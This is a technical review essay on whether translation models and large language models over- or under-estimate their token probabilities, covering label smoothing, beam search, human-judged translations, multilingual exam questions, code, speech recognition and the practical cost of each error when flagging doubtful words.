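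Such figures can occur even when tokens are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a sentence involves 13 independent choices between two equally good words. It then has 8,192 possible translations, each with a probability of about 0.0001, and 1,000 random samples would cover about 11% of the total. Every token probability could still match how often translators use that word.

Ott and colleagues have evidence that translation models spread probability too widely. They replaced a known share of the target sentences in some training data with copies of the source sentence. When copies were rare, the trained model produced exact copies less often than they appeared in the training data. But it also produced partial copies, which the data didn't contain, and exact and partial copies together were about as frequent as copies in the data. The model had moved some probability from exact copies to similar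 sentences. Ott and colleagues suspect this happens because networks compute smooth functions, which can't easily give one sentence a high probability and very similar sentences almost none.

The same transfer could also make token probabilities too low, but the experiment counted whole sentences, so it doesn't show how large the effect was on any one token.

### What label smoothing does to a probability

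The effect of label smoothing is easier to calculate. Ordinary training uses a target of 1 for the reference token and 0 for every other token. With a smoothing weight e and a vocabulary of V tokens, the target becomes 1 − e + e/V for the reference token and e/V for every other token.

Suppose a particular token is the reference in a share q of the cases where some context occurs. Its average target over those cases is

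$$q\left(1-e+\frac{e}{V}\right)+(1-q)\,\frac{e}{V} \;=\; (1-e)\,q+\frac{e}{V}$$

The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the average targets, so a model at this optimum would output (1 − e)q + e/V instead of q. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and the common setting e = 0.1, e/V is about 0.000003 and has almost no effect on likely tokens.

| True probability q | Optimal output | Signed gap |
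|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.63 | −0.07 |
| 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.01 |

Label smoothing thus lowers the probability of every likely token by about a tenth of its value, so the reductions are largest at high confidence. Smoothing alone would therefore produce a reliability curve that rises further above the diagonal toward the right, but the curve that Wang and colleagues found at inference falls below the diagonal there.

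Smoothing could still contribute to their result by combining with other errors. Suppose that without smoothing, a model would over-estimate by 20 points among its most confident tokens and by 2 points among tokens near 0.4. Smoothing would lower these probabilities by roughly 10 and 4 points, leaving the model over-estimating by 10 points among its most confident tokens and under-estimating by 2 points among those near 0.4.

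Measurements under teacher forcing suggest that real models don't reach the smoothed optimum. At the optimum, with e = 0.1, a model's ECE would be about a tenth of its accuracy, or nearly 7 points for a model that gets two thirds of its tokens right. Müller and colleagues tested a smoothed model whose ECE was only 1.9, probably because smoothing mostly cancelled existing over-estimation. The direction of the errors can still match the calculation. Kumar and Sarawagi tested a smoothed Transformer that gave likely tokens too little probability, unlike their unsmoothed LSTM systems.

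The same formula applies to classifiers. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time. At that accuracy, smoothing with e = 0.1 would produce an ECE of about 8.6 points at the optimum, and the measured value was 9.4. Label smoothing could therefore account for an error of that size without any contribution from architecture or pre-training, although the match may be a coincidence.

### Switching off smoothing and dropout

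Wang and colleagues tested label smoothing by retraining their English–German model with and without it. They did the same for dropout, which disables randomly chosen parts of the network at each training step to reduce over-fitting. The results below are for translations generated with a beam size of 10.

| Label smoothing | Dropout | BLEU | ECE (points) | Over-estimated tokens | Under-estimated tokens |
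|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 23.03 | 25.49 | 58.3% | 9.6% |
| on | off | 24.51 | 14.99 | 42.3% | 17.3% |
| off | on | 27.52 | 20.75 | 52.3% | 10.1% |
| on | on | 27.65 | 14.26 | 39.7% | 14.1% |

Label smoothing greatly reduced over-estimation but increased the share of under-estimated tokens, by 7.7 percentage points without dropout and by 4.0 points with it. Dropout also reduced over-estimation. It hardly changed the under-estimated share when label smoothing was off (9.6% to 10.1%) and lowered it when label smoothing was on (17.3% to 14.1%).

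Label smoothing can't be the whole explanation, because 9.6% of tokens were under-estimated with neither it nor dropout in use. In the models with dropout, the share of tokens under-estimated without smoothing was about 70% as large as the share with it.

The exact increases are less certain because the threshold used to calculate these shares isn't stated and may have fallen along with ECE. This doubt doesn't apply to the 9.6%. If the threshold was that model's ECE of 25.49 points, those tokens were in bins with very large gaps, so the under-estimation would be worse than it appears from the percentage.

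The top row of the table resembles the classifier problem, since the model without either method translated worst and over-estimated most, as one would expect from over-fitting. Larger models were also worse calibrated, as Guo and colleagues found for classifiers. When Wang and colleagues doubled the width of both the encoder, which reads the source, and the decoder, which writes the translation, ECE rose from 14.26 to 16.09 points. The over-estimated share rose to 42.3% and the under-estimated share fell to 12.6%. Widening only the encoder left the over-estimated share at 39.7%, so the extra over-estimation seems to come mainly from the decoder.

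Kumar and Sarawagi suggest a further source of over-estimation that older image classifiers don't have. Before each prediction, their LSTM systems average the source words, weighted by attention. A system may divide its attention between several source words because it is unclear which one to translate next, but the average doesn't preserve that uncertainty, so the next prediction can be more confident than it should be. In their measurements, ECE was usually higher when attention was more spread out, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

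### Small datasets and rare words

Wang and colleagues attribute the heavier under-estimation on English–Japanese to its smaller training set, and they found rare tokens over-represented in under-estimated bins. A model that has seen a word only a few times may keep giving some probability to more common alternatives, even when the source leaves no real choice. When the model did write the rare word, it would then often be right despite the low probability. None of the experiments described so far tested this explanation. Over-fitting to a small dataset can also raise confidence, which would explain why the German–English model that Lee and colleagues trained without smoothing over-estimated in every bin.

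Eikema and Aziz's samples also suggest that unfamiliar text affects a model's certainty more than the amount of training data does. On held-out training sentences, all 1,000 samples were different for 37.0% of English–German sentences but only 9.2% of English–Sinhala sentences, although the German model had far more training data. On the separate test sets, the figure rose to 46.7% for German and 84.6% for Sinhala, whose test set came from a different kind of text. The Sinhala model was much less certain on this text, but its accuracy would have fallen too, so the drop in certainty doesn't show under-estimation.

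### TER credit for displaced words

A token probability refers to a specific position, while TER is more flexible about where a word appears, so even a model that has learned the data perfectly could under-estimate.

Suppose that 30% of translators begin a sentence with "yesterday" and 70% put it at the end. A model that begins with "yesterday" should give the word a confidence of 0.3, which would be calibrated under teacher forcing. But if the reference has the word at the end, TER can shift it there and count it as correct. The word then counts as correct wherever the reference puts it, so the signed gap is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7.

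The credit is deserved here because both orders are fine, but in other cases it isn't. If the reference is "he only eats fish" and the output is "only he eats fish", a single shift makes every word count as correct even though the meaning has changed. Words that match by accident inside a badly wrong clause also get undeserved credit.

Undeserved credit has its largest effect at low confidence, because that is where most of the wrong words are. Good words that TER rejects have their largest effect at high confidence, where most words are good. Let a be the share of words that a human reader accepts, r the share of good words that TER rejects, and c the share of bad words that it credits. The measured accuracy is then

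$$a\,(1-r)+(1-a)\,c$$

The next table applies this to a model that is perfectly calibrated by human judgement, using invented rates of r = 0.20 and c = 0.15.

| Confidence and human accuracy | Accuracy measured with TER | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| 0.40 | 0.41 | −0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.735 | +0.165 |

The model appears to under-estimate at low confidence and over-estimate at high confidence, the pattern Wang and colleagues reported. Labelling errors could therefore produce that pattern even if the model's probabilities were correct. The real rates of labelling error are unknown and probably differ between kinds of word, so this shows only that the explanation is possible.

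Two of their other findings fit this explanation. Under-estimated tokens were most common in the first third of a sentence, where the order of the following phrases is still open. The effect was strongest for Japanese output, where the order of phrases before the verb is quite flexible. But open wording at the start of a sentence would lower confidence whatever the labels were, so these findings don't show which explanation is right.

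Relabelling the translations from Wang and colleagues with shifts turned off would show how much of the under-estimation depends on displaced words. Human labels for a sample of low-confidence tokens would show how many of the remaining matches were accidental.

### What beam search selects

Beam search can choose an unlikely token because a very likely continuation follows it. Such tokens may be right more often than their probabilities suggest, since the rest of the sentence supports them.

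This reasoning fails for a perfect model. Such a model's probabilities for the first token of a translation exactly match how often translators choose each token, for every source sentence. Beam search uses only the source and the model's probabilities, so it has no further information about the reference. If it picks a first token with a probability of 0.4, translators still choose that token 40% of the time.

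When a model is imperfect, the search can favour tokens whose probabilities are too high. In Kumar and Sarawagi's example, the correct sentence is "That's awesome". The ideal probabilities for the first word are 0.7 for "That's" and 0.3 for "It's", but the model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The probability of "awesome" after "That's" is 0.6, and that of "ok" after "It's" is 0.91. The model therefore gives "It's ok" a probability of 0.364, slightly higher than the 0.36 it gives "That's awesome".

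In this example, widening the search turns under-estimation into over-estimation. Greedy decoding picks "That's", whose probability is 10 percentage points too low. Beam search picks "It's ok", whose first word has a probability 10 percentage points too high, because its score of 0.4 × 0.91 = 0.364 narrowly beats the 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of "That's awesome". With the ideal probabilities, beam search would have picked "That's awesome", which would have scored 0.42 against 0.273 for "It's ok".

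In principle, the opposite can also happen. If a model gives a good first word too little probability but gives the rest of the translation high probability, beam search can still select that word, and its low probability will be an under-estimate. Experiments are needed to show which case is more common.

The available evidence shows that beam size has little effect on either over-estimation or under-estimation. Wang and colleagues repeated their smoothing and dropout tests with a beam of 100 instead of 10. In all four models, the share of under-estimated tokens changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points, while the over-estimated share rose by 0.4 to 1.3 points. The tests didn't include greedy decoding, so the change between a beam of 1 and a beam of 10 could be larger.

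### Why errors in the model's own prefix push the other way

A model's prefix is the tokens it has already written. If the prefix contains a mistake, the next words may follow naturally from it and still be wrong as a translation, so the model's confidence stays high while its accuracy falls.

Copied sentences are a clear example. Ott and colleagues found that their English–French model gave a very low probability to copying the first source word, about equal to the share of copies in its training data. After three copied words, however, it gave each further copied word a probability near 1. If beam search returns such a copy, one or two of the wrong tokens have low confidence and perhaps twenty have confidence near 1. With a beam of 5, 2.9% of the model's translations were copies.

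A weak model can make the same kind of mistake in fluent English. Dinh and Niehues describe a Chinese sentence about an invention that brought trains, cars and other means of transport. The smallest version of Whisper translated the recording as "There we have it." After "There we", its top candidates for the next word were "are", "have" and "go", which are all likely in English but unrelated to the source.

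A small share of bad prefixes can noticeably affect calibration. Suppose that tokens with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time after a good prefix and 50% of the time after a bad one. If a fifth of these tokens follow a bad prefix, their overall accuracy is 0.82, and the model over-estimates it by 8 percentage points.

Image classifiers show a similar shift when the test pictures differ from the training pictures. Hekler and colleagues tested their models on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as the original. Confidence rose relative to accuracy in every kind of model. This raised ECE by 1.6 to 5.1 points in the older classifiers, which were already over-confident, and lowered it by 2.2 to 3.7 points in the newer ones by offsetting part of their under-confidence. A translation model that slightly under-estimates under teacher forcing could likewise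 over-estimate once it has to continue from its own mistakes.

Eikema and Aziz add that the decoding rule affects how unusual those prefixes are. Random samples from their models resembled human translations fairly closely in length, vocabulary and word order, while beam search produced output that was usually shorter and less like the training data. They conclude that searching for the most probable translation worsens the mismatch between training and inference.

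Researchers could measure how incorrect prefixes affect calibration by having people label a set of translations, then comparing the accuracy of equally confident tokens after correct and incorrect prefixes. This would apply the same criterion for correctness to both groups, unlike Wang and colleagues' comparison of teacher forcing with inference. If accuracy was lower after incorrect prefixes at every confidence level, the under-estimation at low confidence would have to come from the labels or from something that outweighs the effect of incorrect prefixes.

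## Do large language models and other sequence tasks show the same two errors?

Large language models make both errors, but studies rarely measure both on the same output. The models' token probabilities are mostly too low when people judge their translations and mostly too high on questions with one right answer, especially after the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. None of the work from 2025 and 2026 described below reproduces what Wang and colleagues found in dedicated translation models, which over-estimate at high confidence and under-estimate at low confidence.

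### Translation by large language models

Marashian and colleagues used data from WMT24, the 2024 round of an annual translation evaluation, in which annotators had marked error spans in the output of 28 systems. They studied translations from English into five languages by Aya23 and Llama3-70B, the only large language models in the set with open weights. Reusing the original prompts let them obtain the probability of every token in the annotated translations. Each model had 634 annotated translations per language, and 534 of these formed the test set.

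ECE averaged 0.15 for Aya23 and 0.10 for Llama3-70B. The reliability diagram for Llama3-70B pools the development sentences of all five languages, and in its miscalibrated bins accuracy is higher than confidence. The diagram covers only that model, but the ECE values also contain some information about direction, because the over-part can't exceed the share of wrong tokens:

$$O=\sum_{m:\,g_m>0} w_m\,(\text{conf}_m-\text{acc}_m)\;\le\;\sum_m w_m\,(1-\text{acc}_m)$$

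The right-hand side is the share of wrong tokens, and any ECE above that share must be under-estimation. We can estimate the share from a baseline that Marashian and colleagues report. The baseline randomly labels tokens as wrong at the rate seen in the development set, so its F1 score should roughly equal the share of wrong tokens.

| English into | Aya23: ECE | Wrong tokens | U at least | Llama3-70B: ECE | Wrong tokens | U at least |
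|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Hindi | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Japanese | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Russian | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Chinese | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Under-estimation is clearly the larger error for both models in Japanese and Chinese, and for Aya23 in Hindi. For Czech and Russian, this arithmetic doesn't show which error is larger.

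### What a high base rate does

About 95% of tokens are correct, which leaves little room for over-estimation. A token with a confidence of 0.97 can be only slightly over-estimated on average, while a group of tokens at 0.5 is almost certain to be under-estimated. So whenever the model splits its probability between synonyms, it adds to the under-estimation. Stricter annotators would leave more room for over-estimation by marking more errors, and the number marked can differ severalfold between groups of annotators.

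The low probabilities were still weakly informative, because wrong tokens tended to have lower probabilities than correct ones (AUROC was about 0.60 for both models).

One example contains errors in both directions. The source is the mock-archaic "Plougheth mine feeldes", and the Russian output means that the fields are being irrigated. The output's first token, part of the correct "my fields", had a probability of only 0.086. The first token of the wrong verb had a probability of 0.174, and the three tokens that complete it had probabilities of 0.93, 0.914 and 0.894. Many wrong words like this would produce over-estimation at high confidence, but in these translations they are too rare to outweigh the correct tokens.

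### Entropy and confidence stated in words

Marashian and colleagues compared token probability with the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is low when a few tokens hold most of the probability. They also prompted the models to judge each word or token of a translation, without stating that the models had produced it.

| Source of confidence | ECE, Aya23 | ECE, Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|
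| Token probability | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Normalized entropy | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Six-step verbal scale, per word | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Six-step verbal scale, per token | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Number from 0 to 1, per word | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Number from 0 to 1, per token | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| List of doubtful spans | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Entropy did best, but the base rate of correct tokens may explain much of its advantage. Normalizing entropy usually means dividing it by its maximum possible value, about 15 bits for a vocabulary of 32,000. An even choice between two synonyms has an entropy of 1 bit, so it would get a confidence of 1 − 1/15, or 0.93, which is close to the share of correct tokens. Token probability would give it 0.5. Giving every token a score of 0.95 would do better still, with an average ECE of about 0.03 for either model, but it would be useless for finding errors.

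Llama3-70B's stated confidences were also too low wherever they were miscalibrated. The prompts may have contributed, because those for numerical confidences included instructions to look for any deviation from the source, including subtle shifts of tone and style, while the annotators left most such words unmarked. Stated confidence was nearly unrelated to token probability. The highest average rank correlation was 0.13 for Aya23 and 0.16 for Llama3-70B, so the two measures can err in the same direction on average while differing on individual words.

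### Why this doesn't contradict the older translation results

The switch from mostly over-estimation in dedicated translation models to mostly under-estimation here may be due more to the labels than to the models. Wang and colleagues used TER with one reference, which counts many acceptable words as wrong, while Marashian and colleagues used human judgements. Nobody has scored both kinds of model on the same sentences with the same labels.

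Other recent work on language-model translation uses probabilities without measuring whether they are too high or too low. Wu and Monz (2025), in *UvA-MT at WMT25 Evaluation Task*, used a model's average log-probability for a translation as an estimate of its quality. By "calibration" they mean training that raises the correlation between log-probability and quality. In one of their English–German tests, ordinary fine-tuning on more and more good translations raised the rank correlation from about 0.515 to 0.540. A rank correlation stays the same if every score is halved, so it can't show whether the probabilities are over-estimated or under-estimated.

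Wu and Monz also found that the model gave significantly higher scores to its own translations than to those of other systems. If the higher scores don't reflect better translations, a model will look more over-confident on its own output than on other systems' output. Researchers who study calibration should therefore report where the text came from.

### Multiple-choice questions in many languages

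Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of synonyms because only one option is correct. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight families of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on MMMLU, a set of exam-style questions that human translators put into 14 languages besides English. Confidence was the probability of the option the model chose.

| Model | Language | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Direction reported |
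|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | English | 61.2% | 4.6 | close to calibrated |
| Llama 3 | other languages | 41.5% | 23.1 | under-estimation |
| Aya | English | 57.4% | 20.7 | over-estimation |
| Aya | other languages | 45.5% | 26.8 | over-estimation |

Zhou and colleagues link the difference to training. Llama 3's later training concentrated on English, while Aya's developers prioritized covering many languages. Data coverage seems to matter too. Qwen2.5, whose training text covers 29 languages, had an ECE 5.5 points higher in other languages than in English. The difference was 1.6 points for its successor, Qwen3, whose training text covers 119 languages. Of the eight families, only Olmo3 was worse calibrated in English than in other languages, and the difference was slight. These comparisons are between finished models, so other changes in training could also explain the differences.

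If Llama 3's 23.1-point error outside English were all under-estimation, its average confidence there would be about 18%. That is too low if the four options share all the probability, because the likeliest would then have at least 25%. So either some of the error was over-estimation or the model gave part of its probability to tokens that weren't options. The second explanation is plausible, because Zhou and colleagues compute probabilities over the whole vocabulary when they compare the network's layers. A model that gave much of its probability to starting its reply with a word instead of an option's letter would then look under-confident, even if all the remaining probability went to one option. However, Zhou and colleagues also report that calibration stays worse outside English under other ways of scoring the options.

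The description can't fully fit Chinese, where Llama 3 had an accuracy of 23.1% and an ECE of 41.9 points. Under-estimation can't exceed accuracy, for the same reason that over-estimation can't exceed the error rate, so at least 18.8 of the 41.9 points were over-estimation.

The Aya models overestimate probabilities when answering questions and underestimate them when translating. Aya chose the wrong option on more than half of the non-English questions, whereas about 4% of Aya23's translated tokens were wrong, so a probability of 0.7 is too high for the answers and too low for the tokens. The model that Marashian and colleagues tested is larger, though, at 35 billion parameters.

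### The same answer after a different prompt

The direction of the error can also depend on the prompt used when computing the probability. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) had five instruction-tuned models each answer questions from four datasets. They kept each answer and its correctness label fixed and computed the answer's probability in different contexts, as the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

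The answers had an average score of 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had produced them, and the average exceeded accuracy in all 20 combinations. When the same answers followed a bare question, the average fell to 0.149, below accuracy in 18 of the 20. Most of the drop came from removing the instruction. A chat model probably tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so a two-word reply is unlikely even when it is correct.

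Only the first of these scores is confidence in the sense used here, which is the probability the model gave the token when generating it. That score was too high. A study that takes answers from one prompt and probabilities from another could therefore report under-estimation even when the model's probabilities were too high during generation.

### Predicting what people will like

Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, asked models to predict whether a reader of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment, given that reader's earlier reactions. The answer is one token, 1 or 0, and it is correct if it matches the reader's actual reaction.

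Their results include average confidence on correct and on incorrect predictions, which we can use to calculate the over-part and the under-part. The 8-billion-parameter version of Ministral 3 had an accuracy of 53.6%, a mean confidence of 73.6% and an ECE of 20.0 points. The difference between mean confidence and accuracy equals the ECE, so the under-part is essentially zero. The 3-billion-parameter version also erred only upward, by 16.5 points, so it was better calibrated than the larger model, though less accurate.

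Schwager and colleagues could measure only accuracy for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, because its standard interface doesn't provide the probabilities they needed. They note that most leading proprietary models have the same limitation, which helps explain why so much of the evidence comes from smaller models with open weights.

### Speech recognition

Transcription also usually has one right answer. In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) mixed 400 recorded sentences with speech-like noise at 29 levels and transcribed them with a medium-sized English Whisper model. After removing obvious hallucinations, they compared each token with the true transcript.

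The model was reasonably well calibrated in quiet and moderately noisy conditions. Word errors began to rise quickly once the noise was louder than the speech, but ECE stayed fairly stable until the noise was 5 to 10 decibels louder. Up to that point, confidence fell roughly in step with accuracy. ECE was 0.041 in the quietest range and 0.086 in the noisiest.

The share of tokens that were wrong despite a confidence of at least 0.7 rose from 5.0% to 11.1% between those two ranges. Even a calibrated model makes some confident mistakes, so the drop in accuracy within the high-confidence bins in severe noise is better evidence of over-estimation. Hekler and colleagues saw a similar shift in image classifiers tested on new photographs.

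### Computer code and summaries

A generated program has one correctness label, pass or fail, for hundreds of token probabilities. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) measured average token confidence in programs from four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 short tasks, average confidence in passing programs ranged from 0.947 to 0.962 across models, and it was only 0.006 to 0.012 lower in failing programs.

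On BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 harder tasks, two models assigned higher token probabilities in programs that failed than in programs that passed. CodeLlama's average token probability was 0.956 in failing programs and 0.943 in passing ones. The average for the least confident tenth of its tokens was also higher in failing programs (0.730 against 0.602).

CodeLlama passed only 6.5% of the BigCodeBench tasks, although its average token confidence was about 0.955. Rathnasuriya and Yang call these failures over-confident, but the low pass rate doesn't show that the token probabilities are too high, because one wrong token in a hundred can make a program fail. For a 100-token program with that average, the product of the probabilities is at most 0.955¹⁰⁰, or about 0.01, which is below the pass rate. So the model over-estimates if we average the probabilities and under-estimates if we multiply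 them. To measure token calibration, someone would have to identify the tokens that made each program fail.

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* also compares token probabilities with a judgement about whole programs.

A 2026 study of three models found that they systematically over-estimated the chance that their code was secure. Their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by nearly as much as the expected calibration error (ECE), so almost none of the error came from under-estimation. The ECE for token probabilities was about 0.80, but a high probability for each token is little evidence that the whole program is safe.

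For summarization, the evidence doesn't show whether models' probabilities are too high or too low. Dinh and Niehues compared the probabilities of summaries with BARTScore, a quality score based on another model's log-probabilities. The correlations were 0.11 for a small Bloomz model, 0.14 for Llama 3.2 and about zero for Llama 3.3. The test didn't label tokens as correct or incorrect, so there is no accuracy to compare with confidence.

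### What further training does

A base model is a language model trained only to predict ordinary text. Developers usually train it further with instruction tuning, which uses example requests and replies, and often with reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that people or automatic checks rate highly. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarize the usual finding that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that both kinds of further training damage this calibration, even when accuracy improves. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) draws the same conclusion from earlier studies.

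After further training, large language models mostly err toward over-confidence. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports this error in a range of further-trained Llama 3 and 3.1 models. One of them had only supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning isn't necessary for the effect.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities from base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from five providers on four multiple-choice datasets. Many instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all the probability on one option, whatever the question. If confidence is always close to 1, nearly all the error is over-estimation, and ECE is roughly the error rate. A model that is right 70% of the time would have an ECE of about 0.30.

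Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, differed by provider. In gpt-oss and Magistral, the probabilities collapsed onto one option, as they did after instruction tuning. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options in their reasoning, kept their probabilities more spread out, and were calibrated about as well as the base models or better. Müller, Popovič and colleagues suspect that the training methods explain the difference, but they had no access to the details.

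*Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives a reason to expect over-estimation. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the evidence favours the first with a probability of 0.7. A model that gives the first answer 70% of the time is right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, while a model that always gives it is right in 70%. Training that rewards correct answers therefore pushes the model's probability for the first answer toward 1, although the chance that this answer is right is still 0.7. This argument applies better to reinforcement learning than to supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't reward correctness directly.

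Rathnasuriya and Yang found a similar rise in confidence on code. Instruction tuning raised OpenCoder's average confidence from 0.869 to 0.922 on failing programs and by a comparable amount on passing ones, but the probabilities did not get better at distinguishing the two.

Further training can also remove over-estimation. When Schwager and colleagues fine-tuned the larger Ministral model on 57,185 real reactions, its accuracy rose to 75.8% and its ECE fell from 20.0 points to 0.6. Mean confidence was then 0.4 points below accuracy, which could be noise. The training data contained the same kind of unpredictable human choices as the test data, so the model could lower its loss by matching their frequencies.

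None of these studies includes a comparable experiment on translation. Marashian and colleagues didn't test base versions of their two models, so their results don't show whether further training reduced the under-estimation or left it unchanged.

### Entropy calibration over long texts

For stories or articles there is usually no correct next token. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, instead compare a model's uncertainty about its own text with its loss on human text. At step t, both quantities average the same expression, but over different texts:

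$$\text{entropy}_t=\mathbb{E}_{\text{model text}}\bigl[-\log p(y_t)\bigr]\qquad\text{log loss}_t=\mathbb{E}_{\text{human text}}\bigl[-\log p(y_t)\bigr]$$

A perfect model would write text with the same statistics as human text, and so with the same entropy. Cao and colleagues call a model under-confident if its entropy is too high, which tends to make its text incoherent, and over-confident if its entropy is too low, which tends to make its text repetitive.

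Researchers tested base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages, stories and programming solutions. Each model continued a human-written opening of 128 tokens. The model's log loss on the human continuation stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of its own continuation kept rising.

Their explanation is that a model occasionally produces a token it rarely saw in training, and that token then makes the following steps less predictable. In a simplified version, word frequencies fall in proportion to 1/rank^α, and the chance of producing a word seen only once in m training tokens shrinks as

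$$m^{\,1/\alpha-1}$$

For code, α was about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33. For ordinary text, α was close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data barely helps. At an exponent of −0.10, for example, cutting the error to a tenth would take 10 billion times as much data. The measured error followed a similar pattern. In the newer model families, it fell with model size at an exponent of about −0.35 for code and −0.13 for text.

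Instruction tuning lowered the models' entropy, which ended up too low in the largest models. The tuned models also had a higher log loss on human text, so they had become less varied as well as more stable. The size of the effect differed between model families.

Entropy calibration and token calibration can give different results because entropy calibration doesn't measure whether a token is correct. In the earlier example, translators choose "quit" or "handed" equally often and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, so entropy and log loss at that step are both 1 bit. The entropy is calibrated, but a reader who accepts either word would consider both probabilities under-estimates.

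The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose a model has drifted into nonsense, and its next tokens have an average confidence of 0.3 while a reader accepts only 10% of them. The model over-estimates by 20 points when measured by token accuracy. But its probabilities are more spread out than they would be on sensible text, so it is under-confident by the entropy measure. Rising entropy over long texts is therefore not evidence that token probabilities are too low.

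### Directions found so far

The first row repeats the result for dedicated translation models, for comparison.

| Task | Correctness criterion | Model | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | TER with one reference | Dedicated Transformers | Over at high confidence, under at low confidence |
| Translation | Human error spans | Llama3-70B | Under |
| Translation | Human error spans | Aya23 | Mainly under in Hindi, Japanese and Chinese; unclear in Czech and Russian |
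| Multiple choice, English | Correct option | Llama 3 | Close to calibrated |
| Multiple choice, other languages | Correct option | Llama 3 | Reported as under, with some over in Chinese |
| Multiple choice, all languages | Correct option | Aya | Over |
| Short answers, original prompt | Match with an accepted answer | Five instruction-tuned models | Over in 20 of 20 combinations |
| Same answers after a bare question | Match with an accepted answer | Same five models | Under in 18 of 20 combinations |
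| Predicting likes | The reader's actual reaction | Ministral 3 | Over; nearly calibrated after fine-tuning |
| Speech recognition, little noise | Match with the transcript | Whisper, medium | Reasonably calibrated |
| Speech recognition, heavy noise | Match with the transcript | Whisper, medium | Over at high confidence |
| Code | Program passes its tests | Four open code models | High confidence on failures; token direction unknown |
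| Code security | Program is secure | Three language models | Over |
| Summarization | Another model's quality score | Bloomz and Llama | Not measured |
| Long texts | None (entropy against log loss) | Base models up to 72 billion parameters | Entropy too high |

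## What does each direction cost when the probabilities are used?

If a tool uses token probabilities to flag doubtful words for an editor, over-estimation leaves errors unflagged and under-estimation causes correct words to be flagged. Over-estimation can also lead beam search to choose a worse translation, and under-estimation can lead it to reject a good one, especially a long one. Translation quality often falls as the beam gets wider, but miscalibration is only one of several likely reasons.

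### Flagging words below a fixed cut-off

Suppose a tool flags every word with a probability below 0.7, and an editor checks only the flagged words. A translation of 1,000 words contains 170 errors:

| Words | Share correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 30 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 40 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 40 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 60 |

A calibrated model's confidence equals the share correct in each row. The next table compares the calibrated model with models whose confidence is 0.15 higher (capped at 1) or 0.15 lower.

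| Model | Words flagged | Errors caught | False alarms | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 200 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 1,300 |
| Over-estimates | 100 | 60 | 40 | 110 | 1,400 |
| Under-estimates | 400 | 140 | 260 | 30 | 1,500 |

The last column is based on an assumed loss of 3 for each word checked and 10 for each error missed. Checking a word with probability p of being correct is then worthwhile if 10(1 − p) is more than 3, which means p is below 0.7. In general, the best cut-off is 1 − (loss from a check / loss from a missed error). If a missed error were 100 times as bad as a check, as it might be in a medicine leaflet, the cut-off would be 0.99.

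Miscalibration matters here only if it moves words across the cut-off. Words with a confidence of 0.30 and an accuracy of 0.45 are below 0.7 on both measures, so under-estimating them makes no difference to the editor. In Wang and colleagues' tests, translation models under-estimated at low confidence and over-estimated at high confidence, so the over-estimation would do more harm with a high cut-off.

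### Choosing the cut-off from data

A developer can correct for a uniform shift by trying several cut-offs on translations with known errors. In the example, a cut-off of 0.85 makes the over-estimating model flag the same 200 words as the calibrated one, and a cut-off of 0.55 does the same for the under-estimating model. This works for any distortion that doesn't change how the words rank by probability.

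Flagging every word whose confidence falls below a single cut-off doesn't work as a way for a tool to find errors if the model over-estimates one kind of word and under-estimates another. Suppose a model gives 100 names a confidence of 0.8 each and gets 50 right, and gives 100 common words a confidence of 0.6 each and gets 90 right. A cut-off of 0.7 flags only the common words, which catches 10 errors, raises 90 false alarms and misses the 50 wrong names. A cut-off of 0.9 flags everything. No single cut-off flags only the names, so the tool would need a separate one for each kind of word.

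Splitting words into tokens causes a similar problem, because a model often assigns high probability to the later tokens of a wrong word. Marashian and colleagues found that when a probability cut-off flagged at least one token in a word, it flagged on average only 29% of the word's tokens for Aya23 and 40% for Llama3-70B, whereas human annotators had marked whole words. A tool could avoid this by flagging the whole word whenever any of its tokens falls below the cut-off.

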